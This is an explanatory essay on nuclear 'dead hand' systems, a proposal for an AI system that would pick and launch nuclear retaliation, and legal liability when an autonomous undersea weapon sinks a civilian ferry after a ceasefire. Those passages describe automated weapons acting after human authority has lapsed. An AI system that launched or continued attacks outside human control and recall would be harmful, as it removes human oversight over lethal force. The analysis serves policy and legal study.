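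The captain has to work out whether Britain still exists without asking by radio, because a transmission could reveal the submarine's position. Gower says the checks have many stages and take considerable time. In 1983, captains of the older Polaris submarines could begin the procedure after an evident nuclear attack on Britain, or after four hours without any British naval communications. According to Hennessy, one of the last tests is to check over several days whether the BBC's morning radio programme *Today* has gone off the air.

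A submarine's crew can spend days looking for more evidence because an enemy probably can't find them. People in a bunker near Moscow might have had only minutes before another warhead arrived. Good hiding places therefore reduce the risk of a mistake by giving people more time to check.

The British system relies heavily on the crew's discipline. Gower says the submarines have no permissive action links, which are locks that stop a nuclear weapon from working without an outside code. He also says each submarine probably sails with everything it needs to launch. The crew therefore have the physical means to launch before they have the authority. Acton had also heard senior naval figures suggest that a captain might use his own judgement even if the letter contained an order to retaliate.

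A letter can also outlast its author's authority. Naval Gazing (2026), a naval history blog, recounts that when Tony Blair took office in 1997, one submarine was already at sea with a letter from his predecessor, John Major. Nobody could replace it until the submarine returned. This posed a limited problem because Blair could still send orders by radio, and the captain would have opened Major's letter only if Blair and his deputies appeared to be dead.

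In July 2026, Britain's defence ministry told a journalist that it held no information about the command options for prime ministers' letters to nuclear submarine captains, that the Cabinet Office administers the letters, and that superseded letters are not kept (Pashby, *Command options for PMs' apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains*). This protects their secrecy, but it also means that nobody can check whether past prime ministers gave clear or lawful orders.

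### Eisenhower's advance authority

President Dwight Eisenhower authorised his senior commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons, an arrangement known as pre-delegation. In 1956 he let air defence forces use them against bombers attacking the United States. In late 1959 he approved broader instructions for the heads of the Atlantic, European and Strategic Air Commands, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998).

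Eisenhower revised the drafts of the instructions himself, according to Burr (2001), who edited the declassified papers. He worried that careless wording could let someone assume the authority "through accident or misinformation". He said that only six or seven commanders should read the instructions, and he did not want them to pass the authority down without his approval.

To retaliate, a commander needed evidence much like what Perimeter required. The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, a partly censored copy of the instructions to Strategic Air Command, covers a case in which a nuclear attack on the United States "has in fact occurred" and nobody can reach the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The commander had to authenticate the attack by a procedure the president had approved.

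But the authority went beyond retaliation. Burr points out that the instructions for defending American forces abroad did not clearly distinguish nuclear from conventional attacks. If Soviet-led troops had suddenly overrun the Americans in West Germany with tanks, the commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons first.

Under the instructions, a commander's authority lasted only until he could communicate with the president or a lawful successor. He could also call off part of an attack, since the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* directed him to warn bomber crews that he might recall them before they reached their targets.

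In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, an aide to President Kennedy, warned that a commander who couldn't reach Kennedy might respond to a major Russian attack by starting a nuclear war "on his own initiative". Kennedy left the pre-delegation instructions in place, and they applied during the Cuban missile crisis. President Johnson approved very similar ones in 1964. Bruce Blair's research indicates that pre-delegation continued through at least the late 1980s. *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*, a 1998 Los Angeles Times article, cited unnamed sources who said some elements still existed.

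| | Perimeter | British letters | Eisenhower's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who holds authority after the leaders die?** | The crew of a reserve command post, though their freedom to decide is unknown | The submarine's captain, within the orders in the letter | A few named senior commanders |
| **On what evidence?** | Nuclear explosions and loss of the leadership | A long series of checks, reportedly including radio broadcasts | An authenticated attack and no contact with higher authority |
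| **Who can cancel before a launch?** | The leaders, by staying in contact; perhaps the crew, by refusing | The prime minister or a deputy by radio; the captain, by refusing | The president or a successor, once in contact; the commander himself |
| **Who can cancel afterwards?** | Nobody | Nobody | The commander, for bombers but not missiles |

### The case for a dead hand

"Dead hand" is a common name for a system that would retaliate after its leaders had died. The argument for one has five premises:

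1. An enemy that expects nuclear retaliation will not attack.
2. The enemy might attack anyway if it thought it could prevent retaliation by killing the leaders or destroying their communications.
3. An arrangement that can retaliate without the leaders removes that hope.
4. The enemy knows, or at least suspects, that the arrangement exists.
5. The arrangement prevents more wars than it starts by mistake.

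The Soviet Union undermined the fourth premise by keeping Perimeter secret. Belyakov understood the problem and proposed notifying the adversary when the automatic system was switched on. Britain can deter its enemies if they only suspect it would retaliate. Gower argues that an adversary can never be sure the letter doesn't order a strike, whatever it says. A prime minister can therefore write "do not retaliate" without weakening deterrence, provided nobody finds out. A government could also bluff with a machine, but the machine's engineers and operators would have to keep the secret.

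A dead hand might also make leaders more patient. If they are confident they can retaliate later, they don't have to launch as soon as radar indicates incoming missiles. Podvig finds that Soviet forces were built to retaliate after absorbing a strike, and so faced little pressure to "use them or lose them". Under the assumptions in one Soviet document, only about 15% of mobile launchers would survive an attack, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Perimeter helped by giving the surviving launchers a way to receive the launch order.

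In August 2019, the American deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin (2019) made a different argument in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*. They were mainly concerned that newer weapons might leave a president too little time to assess an attack, choose a response and transmit the order. A missile launched from Soviet territory would have taken about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine about 15. They cited an estimate of six minutes for a hypersonic cruise missile, and added that stealthy cruise missiles may arrive without warning.

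They set out four ways to respond:

- Build forces that can absorb a surprise attack, for instance by putting land-based missiles on trucks and trains.
- Strike first when intelligence shows that an attack is imminent.
- Put American missiles close enough to threaten opponents with equally short warning, in the hope of pushing them into arms control.
- Build an AI system that detects an attack, picks one of the responses the president approved in advance, and directs the forces to carry it out.

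Lowther and McGiffin acknowledge that their AI system would go well beyond Perimeter, because it would assess the threat and select the response itself. They also admit that AI has often failed, and that a system can't learn nuclear war through repeated play as it can learn the board game Go. They say their main concern is that Washington confront its shrinking decision time, whichever option it picks.

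Lowther and McGiffin's premise about time is plausible, but it doesn't justify an AI launch system. A president needs to decide within six minutes only if retaliation can't wait. If enough submarines survive, the enemy can expect retaliation hours or days later, which is the logic behind the British letters. Lowther and McGiffin object that absorbing a first strike means accepting the deaths of many Americans. But a faster counterattack wouldn't stop the missiles already on their way. It could save those people only by deterring the attack, and a slower but certain counterattack could do that too. O'Brien (2019) replied a month later in *Whither Skynet* that an American dead hand "should remain a dead issue".

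### False alarms and faulty sensors

Soviet early-warning systems produced several serious false alarms. On 26 September 1983, the satellite system showed several missiles launched from the United States. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false because he thought a surprise attack unlikely, expected a real one to involve far more missiles, and knew the system was new. Investigators later found that the software had misread a signal in difficult lighting.

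Jensen and Sharp, writing for the Lieber Institute, say the world narrowly avoided a nuclear launch because Petrov declined to report the alarm. Podvig thinks this exaggerates the danger. The alarm had apparently gone up the chain automatically before Petrov reported that it was false. Even if the leaders had believed the alarm, the normal next step was the preliminary command, after which they would have waited for explosions.

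In January 1978, the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran a training programme without telling his superiors, to impress a visiting party official. The computers showed a missile attack from China. The alarm reached the General Staff, and officers cancelled it about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land.

Perimeter's defenders can rightly reply that a false radar or satellite alarm in these cases could not have satisfied its conditions, because no bombs had gone off. Lowther and McGiffin can't make the same argument, because their system would be meant to respond before the explosions and so would have to interpret alarms like the one in 1983.

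A crew that waits for explosions before retaliating could still mistake an accident for an attack. In January 1963, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara worried that an American commander with advance authority might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack. Podvig says Soviet leaders might have treated a single explosion as an accident and not retaliated. But if the explosion had killed those leaders, a crew with less information would have had to decide whether it was an accident.

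An illustration with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose that during a crisis the chance of falsely detecting a nuclear explosion is 1 in 1,000, the chance of wrongly concluding that the leaders are dead is 1 in 100, and the chance that the crew goes ahead by mistake is 1 in 10. If these errors are independent, the chance of a mistaken launch is

0.001 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.000001, or 1 in a million

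Now add a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accidental nuclear explosion at the main headquarters. It would set off the detectors and cut communications together, so only the crew could prevent a launch:

0.0001 × 0.1 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000

The shared cause makes a mistaken launch about ten times more likely, and removing the crew would multiply the risk by another ten. Podvig reports that Soviet designers wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic asteroid impact. But that standard would not cover a launch by a crew who had real authority and misunderstood what had happened.

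People can be good at noticing orders that make no sense. In the mid-1970s, a fault sent about thirty Soviet missile command centres an automatic order to go on combat alert. Only one obeyed, while the others recognised the mistake. This supports keeping a crew, though it happened in peacetime. Officers who had just felt the ground shake and lost contact with Moscow might have been less sceptical. The same scepticism could also stop a crew from retaliating after a real attack, which is why governments are tempted to automate.

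### A war nobody can end

Lowther and McGiffin list ending a nuclear war among the purposes of the American command system, along with starting retaliation. A dead hand operates after the people who could negotiate are gone, so an enemy that had launched by mistake, or wanted to stop after one exchange, might have nobody to talk to. Blair describes Perimeter's response as a "massive salvo", which might also leave little to negotiate over.

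Supporters can reply that this prospect makes the threat effective, since an enemy should fear a war that nobody can stop. But retaliation can't deter the attack that triggered it, and it would still kill millions of people. A captain with a British letter can at least wait, look for a surviving government and find out whether the war is already over. Eisenhower's commanders would have lost their special authority as soon as a successor reached them. An automatic system would need a comparable rule, and sensors that detect explosions can't detect a ceasefire offer.

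### Would promises of human control cover Perimeter?

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The following month, the US defence authorisation act for 2025 set a policy that AI should not weaken the principle requiring human action to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. The provision does not impose a ban. A stricter 2023 bill, which would have denied funding for nuclear launches by autonomous systems without meaningful human control, did not become law.

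On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). It demands that, until states eliminate nuclear weapons, "human control and oversight is maintained" over the systems that command them, as quoted by the United Nations. Resolutions of this kind don't bind states. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained. The United States voted no, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Neither the United States nor China, therefore, supported a demand close to what their presidents had affirmed a year earlier.

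The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) describes the resolution as a cautious step, still limited by great-power rivalry and uneven commitments. As of December 2026, no treaty appears to require human control over nuclear launches.

A Perimeter-type system with a crew could probably satisfy the Biden–Xi wording. If the officers in the reserve post can refuse to fire, humans control the decision, although the leaders who activated the system may be dead. If the crew only carries out mechanical steps, as in Blair's account, a government could still claim human control because there are people in the bunker, but the claim would be much weaker. The wording doesn't specify which humans must decide or what they must be free to do.

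The American policy fits Perimeter less well because it concerns decisions by the president. A government could argue that the president had already decided by activating the system. It could make the same argument for Lowther and McGiffin's machine, since the president would choose the responses beforehand, but the machine would conflict with the requirement that a person carry them out. The UN wording is the broadest. It covers the whole command system, with or without AI, so it would apply to Perimeter's sensors and radio links as well as its crew. But it doesn't define "oversight", so a state could claim that one officer watching a panel is enough.

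A more useful commitment would guarantee the crew a right to refuse and some source of information besides the system's sensors. It could also borrow Eisenhower's expiry rule, so that the crew would have to keep trying to reach a surviving leader and lose their authority to fire as soon as one answered.

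## Who is responsible when the commander or the war is gone

A weapon without an expiry rule like Eisenhower's could kill people after its commander has left and the fighting has stopped. A hypothetical case shows how hard it may then be to hold anyone legally responsible.

An enemy navy has borrowed civilian ferries to carry troops. Commander A assigns an armed undersea vehicle an area of sea to patrol and loads the sound of the ferries' engines as a target. A launches the vehicle, which can patrol for three weeks, at noon on a Sunday. It surfaces at six every morning and evening to exchange messages. On Monday B replaces A, whose handover notes mention the patrol. A ceasefire starts at noon on Tuesday, but B doesn't recall the vehicle that evening or the next morning, and later on Wednesday its antenna fails. The navy also returns one of the ferries to its owners on Wednesday. At noon on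 Friday, while that ferry is taking families home, the vehicle detects it, identifies it correctly and sinks it.

We assume that both countries have joined Additional Protocol I and the International Criminal Court (ICC). For now, we also assume that engineers could not have given the vehicle an earlier deadline.

### Did the sinking break the law?

By Friday the ferry was a civilian ship again. The Red Cross position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (ICRC, 2025) explains that a warship or a tank is a military target by nature, but a civilian vehicle that soldiers borrow is a target only while they use it. The same reasoning applies to the ferry, so nobody could lawfully have chosen to attack it on Friday.

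When an autonomous weapon strikes after command has ended, nobody chooses that strike at the time. The law places its duties on the people who plan, decide on and carry out an attack, so responsibility depends partly on when the attack took place. Jonathan Kwik, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, writes in *The Scope of an Autonomous Attack* (2024) that lawyers disagree about how much of an autonomous weapon's activity counts as one attack. Treating every shot as a separate attack that a commander must assess would make autonomous weapons unlawful from the start, while treating everything after activation as one attack would allow a commander to make a single assessment and let the weapon run. Kwik prefers to group strikes that are close together in time and space.

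In an example from an Asser Institute summary (2024), a commander activates a weapon at noon against a tank platoon, and it fires 7 shots at 4 tanks. At three o'clock it fires 6 shots at 4 tanks guarding a city's main routes. Counting each shot as an attack gives 13 attacks, and counting each target gives 8. Kwik's method gives 5, presumably because the platoon counts as one attack and each of the 4 tanks on the separate routes counts as another.

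By that method, a sinking five days after launch, with no other strike near it, was a separate attack. It took place under B's command, and nobody made the judgements the law requires for it. If the whole patrol was instead one attack, A made those judgements on Sunday, and the attack was still under way when the ceasefire began.

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to call off an attack once it "becomes apparent" that the target is civilian. The article's detailed duties, including this one, cover fighting at sea only where it may affect civilians on land. For other fighting at sea, the article requires "all reasonable precautions", though the San Remo Manual, an influential 1994 restatement of the law of naval warfare, contains a similar duty to cancel.

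Nobody could see the ferry, so nothing about it became apparent to anyone. The ICRC rejects this as an excuse, which would let an army reduce its duties by using weapons it can't watch. It says commanders must keep their information up to date before an attack and, as far as feasible, during it, and that instructions issued in advance are not enough on their own. It also says a weapon whose user can't monitor it and switch it off in time must be able to destroy or neutralise itself, with self-deactivation as a backup.

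Other lawyers would let commanders rely on machines more. SIPRI (2023) found that states seem to agree that people may use autonomous functions, within limits, to help carry out their judgements about distinction, proportionality and precautions. *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*, a July 2026 JURIST commentary by Elliot Winter of Newcastle University, describes views on the human role ranging from an ability to cancel attacks to direct control "at all times". Winter prefers the stricter end. A's vehicle would not meet the requirement for direct control "at all times" even with a working antenna, because it spends nearly twelve hours at a time underwater.

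Because it happened during a ceasefire, the sinking could also restart the war. Under the 1907 Hague Regulations, an armistice suspends military operations, and each side must notify its troops officially and in good time. If one side seriously violates the armistice, the other may denounce it and, in an emergency, resume fighting at once. If private individuals break it on their own initiative, the injured side may demand only their punishment and, if necessary, compensation. That exception doesn't cover the sinking, because the weapon belonged to a navy.

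If the vehicle had sunk an enemy frigate on Friday, the attack would have broken the ceasefire but not the rule of distinction, because a warship is still a military target during a ceasefire. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, does not list breaking a ceasefire as a war crime.

The law of armed conflict almost certainly still applied on Friday, because Additional Protocol I applies until "the general close of military operations" and a three-day-old ceasefire does not meet that standard. *Autonomous Weapons and International Law*, a 2017 article by Ford, an American military lawyer, cites a similar finding by the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) that the Geneva Conventions may apply after the fighting ends.

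The answer would be less clear if the vehicle had lain on the seabed until three years after a peace treaty and then sunk the ferry. A war crime must be connected to an armed conflict, and prosecutors would have to argue that A's launch was that connection. If that argument failed, they would need to use ordinary criminal law, and the state would have to answer under human rights law and the rules on the use of force.

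### Commander A, who launched the weapon

To convict A, a court would need both a criminal act and a guilty state of mind. Gaeta (2024) argues in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* that the user of an autonomous weapon always performs the act, even if the weapon hits something she didn't intend. Ford is less sure. He imagines someone activating a system in January that shoots down a civilian airliner in April. If the system was programmed to attack the first airliner it met, the person who activated it clearly caused the deaths. If it picked the airliner from many aircraft, he thinks the answer depends on how well it could tell them apart, whether the commander understood its limits, and whether anyone had tested it in similar conditions.

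Ford's questions are about blame, and Gaeta's answer is clearer on who acted. In the Friday case, A chose ferries as targets and the vehicle sank one five days later. The sinking is still A's act despite the delay.

A's state of mind is much harder to prove. The ICC can convict her of attacking civilians only if she meant to direct an attack at them, but she meant to sink troopships. For most crimes, the Rome Statute requires the accused to have intended the result or known that it would happen in the ordinary course of events. She may have realised that a ceasefire could return the ferries to their owners, but knowing that this could happen is not enough.

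Some scholars accept a lower standard. Ford argues that gross negligence, meaning conduct "blatantly at odds with the prescribed standards", can be enough for a war crime, though ordinary negligence is not. A court that used this test would ask what A knew on Sunday. If every newspaper was predicting a ceasefire within days, her order allowing ferries to be sunk for three weeks was grossly negligent. If the war seemed certain to last another year, the order is easier to defend.

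*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that critics of autonomous weapons misunderstand distinction, which forbids both making civilians the object of attack and attacking indiscriminately. On that reading, sinking one wrong ship doesn't prove a violation. A has a good defense under the first part of the rule because she aimed at troopships. Her defense is weaker under the second part because engine noise doesn't show whether a ferry is full of soldiers or families. The ICRC considers it indiscriminate to activate a weapon against a type of troop carrier if civilian vehicles in the area could be expected to trigger it.

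The ICRC also says users must make sure that anything that triggers a strike while the weapon is active will be a military objective at that moment, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. A's order probably fails this test, since navies eventually return borrowed ferries. But she can fail it without committing a crime that the ICC could punish.

The officers who helped plan the patrol might share her liability. Ford suggests that planners and commanders could be co-perpetrators if they knew a weapon couldn't reliably tell civilians from combatants in the circumstances and used it anyway. The prosecution would have to show that they knew their plan could lead to a crime and accepted that outcome.

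### Commander B, who inherited it

B didn't launch the vehicle, but he had two chances to recall it after the ceasefire began. The obvious charge is command responsibility, which punishes superiors for failing to control their subordinates. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a prosecutor would have to prove that:

- forces under B's effective command and control committed a crime;
- he knew, or should have known, that they were committing it or about to;
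- he failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress it, or to refer it to the authorities;
- the crime resulted from his failure to control those forces properly.

The first condition is the main obstacle. As Ford points out, a "subordinate" normally means a person. Tribunals don't always require the guilty soldiers to be named if they belonged to a unit the commander controlled, but this rule still assumes there were soldiers. Commanders have effective control over people whose crimes they can prevent or punish, and nobody can punish an undersea vehicle. Ford also thinks a weapon autonomous enough to disobey would no longer be a subordinate.

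A prosecutor would therefore need to find a guilty person under B's command. ICTY's *Appeals Judgement Summary for Naser Orić* (2008) shows how strict this requirement can be. Trial judges had sentenced Orić, a Bosnian commander at Srebrenica, to two years in prison for failing to prevent the murder and cruel treatment of Serb detainees. The appeals judges had no doubt that grave crimes had taken place, but they acquitted him. The trial judges had identified only one subordinate as culpable, and had established neither that this subordinate was criminally responsible nor that Orić knew or had reason to know of the man's criminal conduct.

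In the Friday case, B's operators kept to the schedule and followed their orders, and the vehicle can't commit a crime. However careless B was, the charge of command responsibility against B fails unless one of the operators did something criminal, such as hiding the patrol from B after the ceasefire.

### Crimes from before a commander took over

A commander's responsibility also depends on when the crime was committed. In 2003 the ICTY's appeals judges considered the case of Amir Kubura, who became acting commander of a Bosnian army brigade on 1 April 1993. Prosecutors had charged him over crimes that included killings at Dusina more than two months earlier, on 26 January. They argued that he had known or had reason to know of the crimes and had a duty to punish the perpetrators.

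The judges ruled three to two that a commander is not criminally responsible for crimes his subordinates committed before he took command. They found no state practice that supported holding him responsible, and noted that Article 28 refers to forces that "were committing or about to commit" crimes. They said they could not hold anyone criminally responsible if the law was in doubt.

The dissenters thought the existing rule already covered Kubura. The *Partial Dissenting Opinion of Judge Shahabuddeen* warned that crimes could "fall between two stools" if soldiers committed them the day before the command changed, because the old commander would have gone and the new one would have no duty to act. Reports of a crime might also arrive only after the change, so the old commander would never have had a chance to punish anyone.

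Hunt (2003), in *Separate and Partially Dissenting Opinion of Judge David Hunt*, stressed that a commander answers for his own failure to act, so his responsibility depends on whether he was in command when he learned of the crime. He doubted that any officer who knew his men had committed a massacre the week before he arrived would believe he had no duty to punish them. In his view, military manuals didn't mention this duty because it was too obvious.

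The dissenters describe a better rule for running an army, but the majority had good reason not to convict someone under a rule no court had yet applied. The appeals judges in Orić's case declined to revisit the ruling, with two dissenting.

The 2003 ruling helps B less than it might seem, because the argument was about punishing crimes that were already over. When B took command, nobody had yet sunk the ferry. His position depends on when the attack took place:

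| When the attack took place | Who was in command | What the 2003 ruling means for B |
|---|---|---|
| On Sunday, at the launch | A | B does not answer for it, even if he learned of it and did nothing. |
| From Sunday to Friday, as one long attack | A, then B | B could answer for the part after he took over. |
| On Friday, at the sinking | B | The timing doesn't protect him, but none of his subordinates did anything that day. |

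One of the charges against Kubura had a timeline similar to the one in the second row. It concerned cruel treatment of prisoners from January 1993 until at least January 1994, and the ruling excluded only what happened before he took command.

B can't easily plead ignorance, because the patrol was in his notes. The ICTY has held that knowing of a slight risk is not enough to convict a commander, but a weapon with permission to sink ferries during a ceasefire was a serious risk.

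B might argue that he couldn't do much from shore. ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Responsibility Question* discusses Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader whom ICC trial judges convicted in 2016 over murder, rape and pillage by his troops in the Central African Republic. The appeals judges acquitted him in 2018, partly because the trial judges had paid too little attention to the difficulty of controlling troops in another country. That reasoning would help B if the antenna had failed before he took over, but it does little to excuse him for missing two recalls over a working link. He could also have asked his superiors to warn shipping after the antenna failed.

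B's own country could probably punish him more easily than the ICC could. Neglect of duty is commonly an offence under military law, and a court martial wouldn't need to find a guilty subordinate. But the penalty might be small for a sinking that killed families.

### Designers and reviewers

The engineers may have finished the vehicle years before the war. Ford reports that the lawyers Tim McFarland and Tim McCormack found no international war crimes case that supported convicting someone for acts before the conflict began. Gaeta agrees that this generally protects programmers. Gaeta also describes a different view from the lawyer Marta Bo, who argues that programmers keep some control over a weapon after someone else activates it, because they helped decide how it would behave. Bo argues that they could be responsible if they could foresee the risk of a crime.

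Additional Protocol I requires states to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Gaeta suggests that individual reviewers might be criminally responsible for serious failures to do this, but she says the idea still needs study because the treaty places the duty on states.

A good review would at least make it easier to divide the blame. Ford wants each review to specify the circumstances in which the weapon may be used. If the reviewers approved three-day patrols against warships and A ordered a three-week patrol against ferries, A was at fault. If they approved patrols of any length against any ship, the reviewers were partly at fault.

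The families might also sue the manufacturer, but companies that build weapons to a government's specifications often have strong defences. Courts may soon say more about the duties of AI developers in general. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company had developed and tested powerful models without adequate safeguards.

### The state

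The country that launched the vehicle is much easier to hold responsible than any of these people. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state commits a wrong if conduct attributable to it breaks one of its international obligations. This doesn't generally require proof that any official is guilty of a crime. B's arrival doesn't change the state's responsibility, since he and A served the same state.

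A was a naval officer, so her decision to launch was already an act of the state. Ford suggests that an activated weapon might itself count as an "entity" that the state has empowered to exercise governmental authority, but giving a machine that legal status is unnecessary. Gaeta considers it beyond question that a state is responsible for what its armed forces' autonomous weapons do, including strikes that the user didn't intend. Otherwise, she warns, it would be extremely hard to establish that a state had broken the law of armed conflict.

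The government might plead force majeure, the defence that an unforeseen event beyond its control made it materially impossible to comply. This defence is not available to a state that helped cause the situation or took the risk of it. Although the antenna's failure looks like such an event, the navy took the risk that the antenna would break when it sent the weapon to sea for three weeks.

Courts have dealt with similar problems. In 1783 British warships destroyed an American ship, the *Mentor*, off the Delaware after hostilities had ended but before either crew had heard the news. In 1799 the British judge Sir William Scott rejected a claim against the admiral in charge of the station, who had not been at the scene. But he said that if an officer broke a peace because his government had failed to notify him, the government should bear the cost. The same principle suits an autonomous weapon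 that never received notice of a ceasefire.

Two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in 1946, killing more than 40 sailors. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but in its Corfu Channel judgment of 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had not warned the ships.

That reasoning matters after the sinking as well as before it, because A's vehicle may have more torpedoes. A state must stop a continuing wrong. The navy can't recall the vehicle, but it can tell the former enemy and merchant ships where the vehicle is patrolling and what it attacks, keep sending the recall, and search for it. The state must also make reparation for the harm it has done, which here would mostly mean compensating the survivors, the families of the dead and the ferry's owners.

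Responsibility depends on whether the government or the state itself has disappeared. After a revolution, the state continues and the new government inherits its obligations. If the state breaks up, the law is unsettled. In 1997 the International Court of Justice accepted that Slovakia could owe compensation for wrongs committed by Czechoslovakia, but it relied on the agreement Slovakia and Hungary had made to bring the case.

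If an armed group wins a civil war and forms a government, the state generally becomes responsible for what the group did during the war. If the group loses and dissolves, there may be nobody left who can pay compensation. Its former commanders can still face trial, since the Rome Statute sets no time limit on prosecuting war crimes.

### Sparrow's responsibility gap

Many philosophers and lawyers worry that autonomous weapons will cause deaths for which nobody can fairly answer. As Gaeta recounts, Andreas Matthias described this "responsibility gap" in 2004 for machines that learn. Such machines have to make mistakes as they operate, so a society must either accept some harm that is nobody's fault or give up the machines. The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in 2007. It runs roughly as follows:

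1. People can fight a war justly only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths they cause.
2. If an autonomous weapon kills someone wrongly, the candidates are its designers, the commander who used it and the machine itself.
3. The designers can't fairly answer, because the machine makes choices that they could neither predict nor control, and they may have warned its users about this.
4. The commander can't fairly answer, because her orders don't determine which targets the machine chooses.
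5. The machine can't answer, because nobody can meaningfully punish it.
6. Nobody can fairly answer for the deaths, so using such weapons is wrong.

Sparrow had in mind machines far more independent than A's vehicle. The fourth premise doesn't fit the Friday case, because A told the vehicle to sink ferries and it did. Still, it's possible that nobody would be convicted, because A chose the target while it was lawful, and B, who was in command when it stopped being lawful, hadn't launched anything. A simple mine, which makes no choices, could cause the same problem, so making weapons more predictable would not solve it.

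The second premise leaves out the state. Sparrow could reply that paying compensation is different from bearing moral responsibility for a death, which only a person can do. This reply is fair if the first premise is about blame, but it matters less to families who mainly want the state to admit what happened and support them.

The most common reply to Sparrow is that responsibility is fixed when someone deploys the weapon. Wood argues that somebody is almost always obviously responsible for that decision. The ICRC insists that a human always decides to launch and remains accountable, though its 2025 paper expressly leaves aside the difficulty of holding users to account. This reply justifies blaming A for giving a weapon three weeks' permission to sink borrowed ferries, but it is a weaker basis for punishing her, because a court needs intent, or at least gross negligence, and she may have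 had neither.

In 2016, the American law professor Rebecca Crootof argued that an autonomous weapon may seriously violate the law of armed conflict without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly, so there may be no war crime to prosecute. She wanted states to be strictly liable for such "war torts", meaning that they would have to pay whether or not anyone was at fault. Ordinary law treats some dangerous activities the same way. For example, a company that stores explosives may have to pay for the damage if they blow up, even if it took every precaution.

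Crootof's proposal fits the Friday case well. The families wouldn't have to prove what A foresaw or whether B read his notes, and the government would have a reason to use shorter patrols. But a rich state might treat the payments as a cost of war, and it is unclear who would make it pay. Foreign states generally have immunity in national courts for what their armed forces do in war, and the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if the states involved have accepted its authority. A peace agreement could set up a claims commission, but the ferry's passengers would need their government to insist on one.

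*Law at the Speed of AI* raises a different objection to strict liability, one that mainly concerns businesses. If companies can't practically limit what their AI agents do or insure against it, strict liability may discourage them from using the agents at all. That might be a good result for a weapon that nobody can limit or recall.

Existing law on state responsibility already does part of what Crootof wants, since it doesn't depend on convicting A or B. But someone must still show that the state broke an obligation. That is easy when a weapon sinks a civilian ferry during a ceasefire, but harder when a weapon kills civilians near a lawful target in the middle of a war. Strict liability would make the biggest difference in the second case, because the deaths may not have been excessive and so may not have broken any obligation.

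### If the weapon had no expiry and one was feasible

Suppose engineers could easily have set the vehicle's permission to attack to expire. A three-day limit would have ended that permission at noon on Wednesday, two days before the sinking.

A would find it much harder to defend herself. The law requires attackers to take all feasible precautions, and the ICRC defines "feasible" as practically possible, taking military needs into account. If the expiry setting was on her console and she left it off, a prosecutor could make a stronger case for gross negligence. Leaving it off still wouldn't prove that she intended to attack civilians.

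She might reasonably reply that a three-day limit would have defeated the purpose of a three-week patrol, but a fixed deadline wasn't the only option. The vehicle was surfacing twice a day, so its permission to attack could have depended on a renewal each time. If it had lost permission after two missed renewals, it would have stopped attacking at six on Thursday morning, about 30 hours before it sank the ferry.

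A renewal rule would also have required B to approve the attack mission again on Tuesday evening, six hours into a ceasefire, or let it lapse. If he had approved it, a court could judge him for his own decision, and prosecutors wouldn't need to treat the vehicle as his subordinate.

The designers and reviewers would also have more to explain. *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that in civil law a person need only foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it will happen. An AI system's unpredictability is therefore part of the risk and doesn't excuse whoever deployed it. Courts weigh the burden of a precaution against the seriousness of the harm, and adding a timer is a very small burden compared with the loss of a ferry full of people. This reasoning comes from ordinary negligence law, and many countries limit negligence claims over combat, so it may be more useful in weapons reviews than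 in lawsuits.

In March 2026 the ICRC (2026) again called for a treaty that would limit how long autonomous weapons operate. Under such a rule, the lack of a time limit could itself be a violation, even if the vehicle had not sunk anything.

If the vehicle had an expiry timer that failed despite careful testing, A and the engineers would be much less to blame. The state would still owe the families compensation, because they lost just as much and its navy put the weapon in the sea.

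## Rules that governments and scholars have proposed

No treaty in force would have required commander A's navy to put a time limit on the vehicle that sank the ferry. Governments came closest to writing such a rule in Geneva, where the CCW's expert group worked on a draft from 2024 to September 2026. That draft and the policies of individual countries differ on whether someone must be able to stop the weapon, whether its operation must be limited in time and area, whether it may change its own mission, and whether a human chain of command must exist for as long as it runs.

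### The five measures of December 2025

In December 2025 the expert group, GGE on LAWS, provisionally agreed on five measures that states "should" take:

- **A. Chain of command.** Operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command and control, with a human assessing the legal obligations and with due regard for ethics.
- **B. Limits.** Make sure that those responsible can anticipate and control the weapon's effects, including by restricting its types of target, duration, area and number of engagements.
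- **C. Mission changes.** Make sure that the weapon can't significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission.
- **D. Deactivation.** Make sure that the weapon "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or" has a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
- **E. Place and targets.** Keep the weapon within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

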